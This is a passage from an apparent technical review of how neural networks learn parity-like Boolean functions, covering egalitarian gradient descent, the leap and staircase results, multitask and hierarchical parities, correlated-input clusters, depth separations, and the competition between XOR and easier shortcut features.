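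### Equalising the speed of learning

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) attributes the delay to the weights moving at unequal speeds in different directions. The gradient for a hidden layer is a table with one row per unit and one column per input bit. This table is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. Plain gradient descent moves the weights far along the strong patterns and very little along the weak ones. The paper's method keeps the patterns but sets all their strengths to 1.

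They tested it on three parity tasks, using ReLU networks with 50 or 100 hidden units, hinge loss and weight decay. The table gives the number of passes through the training set needed for 95% accuracy.

| Bits n, relevant bits k | Plain SGD | Equalised strengths | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 2 | 7,873 | 109 | 72-fold | 14.5-fold |
| 100, 3 | 1,784 | 115 | 15.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
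| 50, 4 | 5,273 | 254 | 21-fold | 5-fold |

Less time is saved because finding the patterns takes extra computation at each step. A method that uses less computation only gives every column of the table the same length. It took 520 passes to reach 95% with two relevant bits and 120 with three, but never reached 95% with four.

Most of the long delay therefore depends on how the optimiser uses the gradient and is not fixed by the task. This fits the idea of hidden but steady progress towards the rule, because speeding up that progress would shorten the plateau. On parity, plain SGD also moved the weights in a different direction at first, and later turned them towards the region where the equalised method had begun to generalise.

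However, the experiments don't show that the weak patterns contain the relevant bits. The researchers prove their explanation for a linear model with two input features, where the plateau gets longer as one feature varies less. Setting the strengths to 1 also keeps the steps large once the network has fitted its training set and the gradient has become small. Larger steps could account for some of the gain even if the slow directions had no special role. The column method's partial success is compatible with this, since it also keeps the steps large.

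### Silent units in the fastest runs

Leon used the same task as Merrill and colleagues, also with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 examples, and added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain. He tested them in different combinations, with 20 runs for each. The fastest combinations all included *homeostasis* and *structural plasticity*. Homeostasis adjusts each unit's threshold so that the unit is active on about 12% of examples. Structural plasticity keeps only the 35% of connections with the largest weights and updates this selection every ten passes.

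The table shows three pairs of settings. Within each pair, the settings match on these two mechanisms and differ in some of the other five. A silent unit responds to none of the training or test examples. The numbers of passes are averages over the runs that reached perfect accuracy.

| Homeostasis | Structural plasticity | Passes to perfect training accuracy | Passes to perfect test accuracy | Silent units |
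|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 16 | 17 | 83% |
| yes | yes | 16 | 17 | 56% |
| no | yes | 26 | 35 | 47% |
| no | yes | 25 | 35 | 27% |
| yes | no | 20 | 66 | 61% |
| yes | no | 20 | 62 | 14% |

In the fastest settings, most of the hidden layer was silent and the delay had almost disappeared. But the share of silent units doesn't predict speed well. Within each pair, the share varies widely while the times hardly change, and the setting with 61% silent units was among the slower ones. Active units may also be unnecessary. In the second row, 44% of the units were active somewhere, but about nine units were enough to reproduce the network's decisions.

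Leon measured the silent units after training, so these figures can't show whether units fell silent gradually before the network generalised. They do show that a network can learn the rule without first spending a long period at perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy. Any hidden progress the task requires can happen while the network is still fitting its training examples.

The 12% target may suit this task well. A conjunction of three random bits is true on 12.5% of inputs, so homeostasis pushes each unit to fire about as often as a detector for one of the eight combinations would. Leon also found homeostasis helpful on noisy XOR clusters, which suggests that this match only partly explains the benefit.

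### Looking for progress before the jump

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for early signs of the rule in a related task they call parity matching. The input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 47, and the label is true if both are odd or both are even. This is the negation of XOR applied to "the first number is odd" and "the second number is odd", but neither feature is an input bit, because each number is one-hot encoded in its own 48 inputs. The network has four hidden layers of 128 tanh units and trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

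In four runs with a plateau of at least 5,000 passes, the researchers applied three progress measures:

- For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the part of the network's output that follows the pattern of the rule and calculated the test loss from that part alone. It started to fall only about 50 passes before the ordinary test loss.
- The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early and then changed little.
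- The share of the variation in the last hidden layer that follows the rule stayed near zero until about the time of the jump.

None of these measures shows steady progress through the plateau. A change that matters could still occur without affecting them, and Lin and Wang found evidence of one by changing the weight decay. At many points in the plateau, they raised or lowered the weight decay by up to 5% for 500 passes, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised.

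Early in the plateau, the size of a change in weight decay had no consistent relation to when the network generalised. In one run that generalised after more than 9,000 passes, a pattern appeared at about pass 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. From then on, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Over the plateaus of 30 runs, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training set, so a slow drift in the norm doesn't explain why the pattern appeared.

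The researchers also took the perturbed and unperturbed networks, each at the point where it first reached 95% test accuracy, and blended their weights in different proportions. The blends often had a much higher test loss than either network after early interventions, but not after late ones. So early interventions could lead training to a different solution, while late ones mainly changed when training reached its solution.

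This suggests that the network made progress during the plateau, but not steadily, because its response to weight decay changed partway through. The experiment also includes an intervention that Merrill and colleagues' study lacked. Lin and Wang found the same change from unordered to ordered effects in a version of Merrill and colleagues' task with 50 bits, three of them relevant, and 550 training examples. Weight decay therefore affects when a network generalises on sparse parity, but this doesn't show that it does so by selecting a small group of units.

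Only 24 of the 508 sparse-parity runs met the researchers' requirements, which included a long plateau and a rise in test accuracy without reversals, so the results may not hold for runs that improve in several stages. Lin and Wang calculated the three progress measures only for parity matching. In that task, no small set of input weights corresponds to the rule, because the network has to learn separately whether each number is odd. The late movement of those measures therefore doesn't contradict gradual growth of the relevant weights in sparse parity.

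## Targets with intermediate steps: staircases and composed parities

A parity of three bits gives gradient descent very little to work with until it has found all three. Adding two simpler terms to the target removes most of the difficulty. Compare these targets, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are hidden among n random bits coded +1 and −1:

y = x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second target takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the network predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no label, and the usual loss is squared error. Both targets depend on the same three bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that any method that only weights features chosen in advance needs at least on the order of n³ examples for either target. A network that changes its features can learn the second target from a number of examples proportional to n, but the same training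 regime is not enough for the first.

### How one bit makes the next detectable

The difference shows up in a single hidden unit with a smooth activation function, an output weight of 1 and small weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the relevant bits. Early in training, the push on each weight is the average of y times that bit times the unit's slope. The slope itself depends on the bits, approximately as

α + β(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) + γ(w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₁w₃x₁x₃ + w₂w₃x₂x₃)

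where α, β and γ are the average first, second and third derivatives of the activation function. Averaging over random bits leaves only the products that match. The table gives the largest remaining term of each push.

| Target | Push on w₁ | Push on w₂ | Push on w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | γw₂w₃ | γw₁w₃ | γw₁w₂ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | α | βw₁ | γw₁w₂ |

In the second row, w₁ grows from the start because x₁ is correlated with the target. Once w₁ is no longer zero, the unit's slope depends on x₁, and the term x₁x₂ then pushes on w₂. Together, w₁ and w₂ produce a push on w₃. In the first row, every push requires two other weights to be large already.

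If α, β and γ all equal 1 and the steps are very small, the weights for the second target grow from zero as t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. For the parity, we start each weight at 1/√n, its typical size in a random weight vector of length 1.

| Time | Second target: w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Parity, n = 100: each weight | Parity, n = 10,000: each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
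| 1.7 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 9 | | | | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| 99 | | | | | 1.00 |

The approximation breaks down once the weights approach 1, and it leaves out how the error shrinks as the network improves. It still shows that the time for the second target doesn't depend on n, while the time for the parity grows like √n. Training on one example at a time widens the gap, because the steps have to be small enough for the noise to average out.

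### Staircases and leaps

A target has the *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new bit. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends this to terms that add more than one new bit by defining the *leap* of a target. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, under the ordering that makes this number smallest.

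| Target | New bits per term | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The second row shows that a large product does not hinder learning when simpler terms have already revealed all its bits. A leap of 1 is the same as the merged-staircase property.

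In the 2023 paper, Abbe and his co-authors conjecture that SGD on one fresh example per step needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n if the leap is 1. For six relevant bits among 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps for a trained network | Examples for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
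| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 1 trillion |

A single extra term, halfway up, cuts the predicted number of steps by a factor of a million.

### What the proofs cover

The 2022 results concern wide networks with one hidden layer, smooth units and an output that averages over the units. Training uses fresh batches, and the number of steps times the learning rate stays bounded as n grows. Abbe and colleagues prove that in this setting, a network can't learn a target that lacks the merged-staircase property from a number of examples proportional to n. The starting weights on the relevant bits shrink towards zero as n grows. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the gradients for w₂ and w₃ are both zero when both weights are zero, so weights that start at zero stay there.

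Conversely, they prove that networks can learn almost all targets with the property. "Almost all" means that if we fix the terms and draw their coefficients from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing an exception is zero. The proof trains the hidden layer first and the output layer second. It uses an activation function that equals (1 + z)^L near zero, where L = 2^(8P) for P relevant bits, so L is about 17 million for three bits. The appendix extends the result to more ordinary smooth activation functions, under some technical conditions. For targets of the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with any nonzero coefficients, the requirements are milder. The activation function must have enough derivatives, and those up to order P must be nonzero at z = 0.

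The exceptions come from symmetry. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limit of large n, every unit then keeps equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and equal weights on x₃ and x₄. The network therefore can't learn x₁x₃ without learning x₂x₃ equally, and x₂x₃ isn't in the target. Abbe et al. simulated another symmetric target, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, and the error didn't reach zero. Changing two of the coefficients to 0.99 and 1.01 was enough for the network to learn the target.

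The conjecture about larger leaps is still mostly unproven. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for normally distributed inputs, where variables can also appear in higher powers and the leap counts those powers. They again train the layers one after the other, keep the units' constants fixed, and limit the size of the hidden weights after every step. The main proof covers sums in which each term contains all the variables of the previous one. For random bits, they show that any algorithm that receives only noisy averages of y·g(x) needs at least on the order of n^leap queries. This bound doesn't formally apply to SGD, which sees individual examples. They also conjecture that several passes over the same training set would reduce the number of examples needed to about n^(leap/2), or n for leaps of 1 and 2.

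### A series of plateaus and drops

With more than one large leap, the loss should fall in stages. Abbe and his co-authors trained a network with 300 sigmoid-like units on

y = x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

with 100 input bits, training both layers at once with a constant learning rate. The leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network picked up x₁ in roughly n steps, the next two terms in about n³ steps each, and the last in about n⁴. By Parseval's theorem, the squared error equals the sum of the squared coefficients still missing, so complete learning of one term at a time would take it from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

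Five-layer networks showed the same pattern on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, and the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of input bits rose from 50 to 400. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where every leap is 1, a two-layer network's weights became concentrated on the three relevant bits within 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

The earlier paper includes an experiment on staircases with missing steps, using n = 100 input bits. When a four-term staircase lacked the term x₁x₂, training escaped the plateau after about n², or 10,000, examples. When it lacked both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, training took about n^2.7, or 250,000. These exponents are higher than the 1 and 2 in the later conjecture, but the researchers calculated them at a single value of n, where a large constant can't be distinguished from a larger exponent. The experiment therefore supports the ordering of the two targets more than the exact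 rates.

#### The weights between drops

During a plateau, the weights are near a *saddle*, a point where every slope is zero although some combination of changes would lower the loss. In the example with 14 relevant bits, the network on the second plateau has already learned to use x₁ but not x₂ to x₅. The weights on those four bits grow slowly at first and then faster, as in the simplified PolyNet on a single parity. Once these weights are large, the output weights can fit the new term quickly, and the loss drops.

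For a single product of variables, the 2023 proof describes the start and end of this process. If hidden-layer training stops too early, by a factor of a power of log n, each weight has moved by only a small fraction of its starting size. If the layer is also narrow enough, even the best output weights then leave nearly all of the error. By the end, the relevant weights in about half of the units have kept their starting signs and grown to a common size, set by a limit in the algorithm, while the irrelevant weights have hardly changed. With several nested terms, a unit's starting signs have to suit every term, so the proof guarantees this outcome for only about a quarter of the units when there are two terms and an eighth when there are three.

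As in the proofs for a single parity, these units respond to a signed sum of the relevant bits, and only the output layer combines the units to form products such as x₁x₂. The target's intermediate steps therefore determine the order in which the hidden layer comes to depend on the bits, but the hidden layer need not represent those steps as separate features.

A network can also find the relevant variables before it fits the target. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly concentrated its weights on the three variables but then had trouble fitting the terms. A five-layer network fitted them sooner, although two layers are enough to represent this target.

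### Why a wide AND is slow despite having every step

The AND of k bits has every intermediate step one could ask for. The product of all the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2 is 1 when every bit is true and 0 otherwise. Doubling it, subtracting 1 and multiplying out gives

AND = −1 + 2^(1−k) × (sum of the products of all subsets of the k bits)

where the empty subset contributes 1. The single bits come first and the larger products bring in nothing new, so the leap is 1 for every k. However, all the terms share the same small coefficient.

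| k | Coefficient of each term | Share of inputs labelled true | Examples needed for ten true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 40 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 6.25% | 160 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 10,240 |

At k = 10, the average gradient on a relevant weight is 256 times smaller than at k = 2. A network that always answers "false" is right on 99.9% of inputs and has a squared error of 0.004, so the loss can't fall much further.

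Noise makes this worse at first. If every example contributes +1 or −1 to a push, a signal of 0.002 stands out only after about 260,000 examples. But the constant term is easy to learn, and once the network outputs about −1 everywhere, nearly all the remaining error comes from the rare true examples. All ten relevant bits are true in each of these, so after ten such examples the contributions to a relevant weight add up to 10 units, while those to an irrelevant weight typically cancel down to about 3. The number of examples needed to learn a wide AND therefore grows like 2^k, because only about one example in 2^k is true.

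This is still far less than for a parity of the same width. With 100 input bits and k = 10, the conjectured number of steps for parity is 100⁹, or 10¹⁸. The leap is the same for a two-bit and a ten-bit AND because it depends only on which terms are present. It describes how training time grows with n for a fixed target, and the extra time needed for small coefficients is part of the constant factor.

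AND is also symmetric in all its bits, so the theorem about almost all coefficients doesn't cover it. But the symmetry doesn't rule out learning either. AND depends only on how many of its bits are true, so a hidden layer with equal weights on every relevant bit can represent it.

The problem disappears if half of the training examples are labeled true, as in Adler and colleagues' experiments, because the correlation between each relevant bit and the label is then about 1/2 for any wide AND. The slowness comes from combining a wide AND with uniformly random bits.

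### Many parities and one smooth loss

A network can also learn many separate targets at once. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues used *multitask sparse parity*, a collection of parities on different sets of bits, to model how networks acquire skills. In their account, networks learn each skill suddenly and tend to learn frequent skills first, and the many sudden gains add up to a smooth overall improvement.

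Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, tested this with 64 tasks, each a two-bit parity. Each example contained 64 random bits, 32 of them irrelevant to every task, and an identifier of the task to solve. A task's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common task made up about 21% of the examples and the rarest about 0.3%. An average batch of 512 had 108 examples of the most common task and fewer than two of the rarest. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units.

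The loss on each task fell abruptly, but at a different time for each. The average loss, weighted by frequency, fell much more smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times broader than the median transition for a single task. A smooth training curve can therefore average over sudden drops on individual tasks. The weights responsible for each drop may still have changed gradually, as they do on the plateau of a single parity.

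The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80 in the main run and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four others with different starting weights or reassigned frequencies. Frequency therefore only partly predicts the learning order, even though every task was a parity of two bits.

The staggered drops in loss can also add up to a power law. If the r-th most common task has a frequency proportional to r^−(1+α), a network that has learned the K most common tasks has a remaining loss proportional to K^−α. Minniti and colleagues trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponents within 6% of those predicted. The exponents for the number of examples were less stable. When the predicted exponent was 0.17, the fit gave 0.19 in the first half of the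 chosen range and 0.11 in the second.

### XORs joined by NAND

The 504 tasks came from a second design in the same paper, *hierarchical sparse parity*, in which the tasks form trees. Each task has its own XOR of two bits. The root task returns that XOR, and every other task returns the NAND (false only when both inputs are true) of its own XOR and its parent's answer. The network receives the bits and a task identifier, but not the tree or the intermediate answers. If the tasks combined their values by XOR instead, each tree path would reduce to one larger parity, and the order of the steps wouldn't matter.

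We can find the leap of such a task with the formula for AND. If p is the parent's XOR and q the child's own, the child's answer is

1/2 − p/2 − q/2 − pq/2

Both XORs appear as separate terms, each with a coefficient of −1/2. Each XOR adds two new bits and their product adds none, so the leap is 2, the same as for a single XOR and lower than the 4 of a four-bit parity. One level further down, a task's own XOR has a coefficient of −3/4, and the two XORs above it have coefficients of 1/4. A network can therefore detect all three XORs directly from the lower task's labels, without having learned the tasks above it.

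#### Are the intermediate values learned?

Minniti and colleagues checked the loss for signs of the intermediate values. If a label is the NAND of two balanced, independent values, the lowest achievable loss is 0.81 bits when neither value is known, 0.5 bits when one is known, and 0 when both are. The middle figure is 0.5 because the known value is false half the time, and the label is then certain to be true. The other half of the time, the label is equally likely to be true or false.

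In one experiment, a network was trained on 32 tasks, each combining a private bit with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. On one highlighted task, the network's outputs reflected the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps before falling to zero as the network learned the shared parity. The plateau matches the prediction, but it comes from one task in one run.

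The loss level depends only on the outputs, so it is weak evidence about the hidden layers. The private value was one of the input bits, so it was readable before any training. When that bit is true, the label is the opposite of the shared parity, so a network that always answers correctly must distinguish the parity's two values on those inputs. When the bit is false, the label is always true, so the outputs don't show whether the network computes the parity. Minniti and his co-authors acknowledge that the run doesn't establish that the network carries out the planted steps. Finding out would require probes with an untrained baseline and interventions on the hidden units.

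#### Parent first or child first

In a separate experiment with only roots and children, the researchers varied how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents and recorded which the network learned first. They followed 96 parent–child pairs across three runs.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 |
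| 5 | 73 |

The functions were the same in all three conditions, so the planted hierarchy doesn't determine the order of learning. When children were five times as frequent, a model that treated every task as independent also predicted the loss better than a model that counted a child as learned only after its parent. Their median errors were 0.07 and 0.14 bits, respectively.

A network that learns the parent task first may be reusing its answer, but the order alone doesn't show that. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, frequency alone accounted for most of the variation in learning time. Each additional level multiplied learning time by about 1.14, a small increase that doesn't suggest the network had to learn the level above first.

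### Parity of correlated inputs

The staircase makes parity easier to learn by adding terms to the target. Correlations among the inputs can have a similar effect while the target remains a parity. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026), the label is a function of a few hidden bits. The network sees only a cluster of noisy copies of each hidden bit, and each copy is wrong with probability δ.

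Suppose three hidden bits have 100 copies each, δ = 0.2, and the label is the parity of the three bits. As in ordinary parity, no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the label. But the product of any three inputs, one from each cluster, has a correlation of 0.6³, or about 0.22, with the label. A million of the 4.5 million possible triples are of this kind, whereas only one triple would be informative if the 300 bits were independent.

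For a hidden unit, the advantage is already present in the random starting weights. With independent inputs, each relevant bit accounts for about 1/√300, or 0.06, of the typical size of the unit's sum, and this share shrinks as inputs are added. With clusters, each hidden bit contributes through all its copies, and its share is about

(1 − 2δ)/√3 = 0.35

whatever the number of inputs. The long phase in which small relevant weights have to grow out of the noise is therefore largely unnecessary.

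Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers of two-layer networks with 1,000 ReLU units together on this task, using fresh examples. With δ fixed at 0.2, the number of examples needed levelled off as the number of inputs grew. With 300 inputs, the number needed rose as δ approached 1/2, where the copies carry no information. Normally distributed copies with the same average and variance gave similar trends.

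The theorem covers any function of a fixed number N of hidden bits. The number of examples needed grows only like log²n, as long as the copies are informative enough and no cluster is too weak. The proof uses a network with on the order of 2^N hidden units and a polynomial activation function of degree at least 2^N. The hidden layer is trained for a single step, and then the output layer is trained. After the first step, each unit's sum depends on the hidden bits approximately through one random weighted combination. This combination has a different value for each of the 2^N patterns, so units with different constants can distinguish all the patterns. The hidden layer in the proof therefore holds enough information to recover every hidden bit, even when the target is only their parity.

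The researchers also classified blood cells into three types from the activity of their genes, many of which vary together. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was nearly the same whether the network used 200 genes or more. This supports the claim about redundant inputs, but the experiment doesn't test parity, because a network may be able to recognise cell types from individual genes.

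### When the steps need depth

The targets in the leap results depend on a fixed number of bits. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study targets that involve all n of them and contain products of up to n bits. For n = 8, the terms of their main example are:

| Level | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆, x₇x₈ |
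| 2 | x₁x₂x₃x₄, x₅x₆x₇x₈ |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ |

The coefficients give each level an equal share of the target's total squared size. Every term above the first level is the product of two terms from the level below, and Ren and colleagues call such targets *hierarchical staircases*. This example has a leap of only 2 at any size. A shallow network may still be unable to represent the target, because a large share of it lies in products of very many bits.

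They prove that when n is large enough, networks with a fixed number of layers have substantial error on such targets, even if the number of units grows like a power of n. The proof replaces each activation function with a polynomial and shows that the whole network is close to a polynomial of degree well below √n. Such a polynomial can't reproduce products of √n or more bits, and at least a third of the target's squared norm comes from those products.

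Networks whose depth grows with log₂n can learn the targets. For n = 8, the first stage tests products of two input bits against the target and keeps the four that are correlated with it. The next stage multiplies those products and tests again. This avoids searching through all 256 subsets, and the numbers of units, examples and operations grow like a power of n. Unlike the two-layer networks, these networks compute the intermediate products as separate values.

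However, these features come from the training procedure, which fits one layer at a time by coordinate descent, changing one weight at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary SGD would find the same features. The lower bound applies only to networks with smooth units such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, and with weights of limited size. A single sine unit can compute the parity of all n bits, but its weight vector has length about 1.6√n. For a network with two hidden layers, the theorem allows a layer's weights to amplify its input by at most n^0.00025, which is barely more than 1 for any practical n.

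## XOR and parity labels beside an easier predictor

The easy terms of a staircase help a network because they share bits with the harder terms. An easy predictor made of unrelated bits doesn't help in this way. Suppose the label is the XOR of two bits, and a third bit agrees with the label on 90% of the examples. A network that copies the third bit is right 90% of the time without learning anything about the other two. Researchers call such a predictor a *shortcut* or a *spurious feature*. For example, the background of a photograph often predicts the object in the foreground.

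Paren describes competing features with two terms from *On the foundations of shortcut learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues. *Predictivity* is the share of examples on which a feature agrees with the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. In the example, XOR is more predictive but the third bit is more available. Predictivity is easy to calculate, but researchers have no agreed measure of availability. Some count the straight pieces in the boundary that a feature requires, and others check how well a linear probe reads the feature before training. Paren measures the availability of a parity by its number of bits.

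### A weaker predictor displaces XOR

Hermann and Lampinen used their 32-bit inputs to test how a feature's predictivity and availability trade off in determining whether networks rely on it. One half of each input carries a linear feature, and the other carries the XOR of two of its bits. For each example, they chose the label, then decided at random, separately for each half, whether its feature would agree with the label. They then drew the bits to match. The XOR feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the linear feature's predictivity ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%.

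The networks had four hidden layers and trained on all 256 examples at every step. Hermann and Lampinen measured how much a network relied on one feature by testing it on inputs where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

The networks relied on XOR when the linear feature predicted little, and switched to the linear feature as its predictivity rose. But they switched too early, since at 80% predictivity they already relied more on the linear feature, although XOR was right more often. Because the two features err independently, we can calculate how much accuracy the networks lost by switching early.

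| Linear feature | XOR feature | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% |
| wrong | right | 18% |
| right | wrong | 8% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% |

The XOR and linear features predict different labels on 26% of the examples, and XOR is right on 69% of those. Always using XOR is therefore the best policy, with 90% accuracy compared with 80% for the linear feature.

The 256 examples were enough to pick out the correct pair of bits. The XOR of that pair matches the label on about 230 of them, while the best of the other 495 pairs would typically match on only about 152. Gradient descent still didn't find the XOR feature once the linear feature was predictive enough.

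#### Decodability before, during and after training

Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer. In the untrained network, the probes decoded the linear feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature no better than chance. XOR is easy to decode from a random layer that receives only two bits, but here 30 other bits and several layers made it harder to decode.

When the linear feature had a predictivity of 65%, both its decodability and the networks' reliance on it rose sharply early in training. Both fell as the networks learned XOR, though not to chance. XOR became decodable, but even at the end of training the networks used it less than 80% of the time. These results are averages over five runs.

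After training, linear probes could decode the linear feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label. They could decode XOR reliably only from networks that used it, and not from those that relied on the easier feature instead.

The networks might still have represented XOR in a form that a linear probe can't decode. To check this, Hermann and Lampinen fitted probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, using 2,048 examples. The accuracy of these probes on XOR also fell steeply as the linear feature became more predictive. They were slightly more accurate than linear probes fitted to the same examples, mostly when the linear feature's predictivity was moderately high.

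Probes read individual input bits more accurately than their XOR. Accuracy on a single bit was about 80% even from the half whose feature predicted nothing, but that is too noisy to rebuild XOR reliably. If the errors on two bits are independent, the XOR of the two readings is right only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on about 68% of inputs. This may be why the nonlinear probes gained so little.

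#### Forecasting the winner

Networks trained on images showed a similar preference. Hermann and Lampinen made images in which two properties, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, probes could decode colour most easily, then shape, then texture, so decodability in the untrained network predicted which property a network would use. Training sometimes made the other property less decodable than it had been in the untrained network.

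In other image sets, one property predicted the label perfectly and a second predicted it only partly. Training generally left the second property as decodable as before or less so. The strength of its correlation with the label made little difference until the correlation became very high.

### Easy features dominate even when a network learns both

Competition for a single label can't fully explain why easy features dominate. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks with two outputs, one for each binary feature. The hidden layers of these networks closely resembled those of networks trained on the linear feature alone.

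In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network with 32 random input bits and two separate outputs. The easy output had to copy one bit, and the hard one had to give the parity of four other bits. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs. They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained.

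The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the network's activations than the parity did. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the parity. The two directions along which the activations varied most separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still predicted the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity fell to chance. Recovering the parity took at least four directions.

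A feature can explain little of a layer's variance and still be fully available to the output. For example, a layer could have two units with values 3a and p, where a is the easy bit and p is the parity, both +1 or −1. The easy bit accounts for 90% of the variance and the parity for 10%, but the output can read both without error. A shift of more than 1 is needed to flip the sign of the parity unit, compared with more than 3 for the easy bit's unit.

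Lampinen and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they intervened on one of their trained networks. Shifting the hidden activations along one feature's direction flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the other. The exception was a very large shift along the parity direction, which also changed answers for the easy bit, but smaller shifts were enough to flip the parity. Both directions therefore affected the output, and a feature's share of the variance was a poor guide to how much it mattered.

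#### Learning order and the many ways to represent parity

One possible cause is that networks learn easy features first. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by adding the easy bit only after a network had learned the parity. This narrowed the gap, but the easy bit still explained more of the variance.

A hard feature also has more than one natural representation. Lampinen et al. (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that the natural representations of a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while those of a nonlinear feature may not be. The hand-built solutions for XOR showed this, since one layer can contain "a and b" together with "a or b", and another "a and not b" together with "b and not a".

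Hermann and Lampinen compared these two layers by tabulating, for each layer, the distance between its activations for every pair of inputs. The two tables are negatively correlated (about −0.79 with straight-line distances), although both layers compute the same function.

A network might therefore hold a lot of information about the four parity bits, with little of it aligned with their parity. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all patterns of the relevant bits, which covers every possible function of them. When the network learned parity and the easier feature together, a large gap between the two remained. When it learned parity first, the gap vanished and sometimes slightly reversed. The order of learning and the information not aligned with parity together account for the difference, though neither is enough alone.

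Features that were true in only 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally hard features that were true in half of them. The bias towards easy features appeared with both tanh and ReLU units, even though these differ in how far they preserve groupings that the label doesn't require. The bias was larger in deeper networks and depended little on width.

The bias has exceptions. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, eventually developed a slight bias towards hard features. In one set of image experiments, networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first.

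The bias can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers used the two features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied more on the easy one when both were strong.

### A third bit that usually matches XOR

These experiments show a preference for easy features. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive that preference from the gradient in the smallest interesting case, where the label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of two of the d input bits. A third bit, x₃, differs from the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so a smaller λ means a stronger shortcut. The remaining d − 3 bits are random.

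Examples where x₃ agrees with the label form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*. A network that copies x₃ gets every minority example wrong, but with λ = 0.01 its overall accuracy is still 99%.

Apart from the third bit, the setting is the one in which Glasgow proved that SGD learns XOR.

#### Why the third bit gets a head start

At the start, the output is close to zero and each unit is active on half of the inputs. Consider a unit whose output weight is a. Averaged over fresh examples, the push on its weight from x₃ is approximately

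a × (1/2 − λ)

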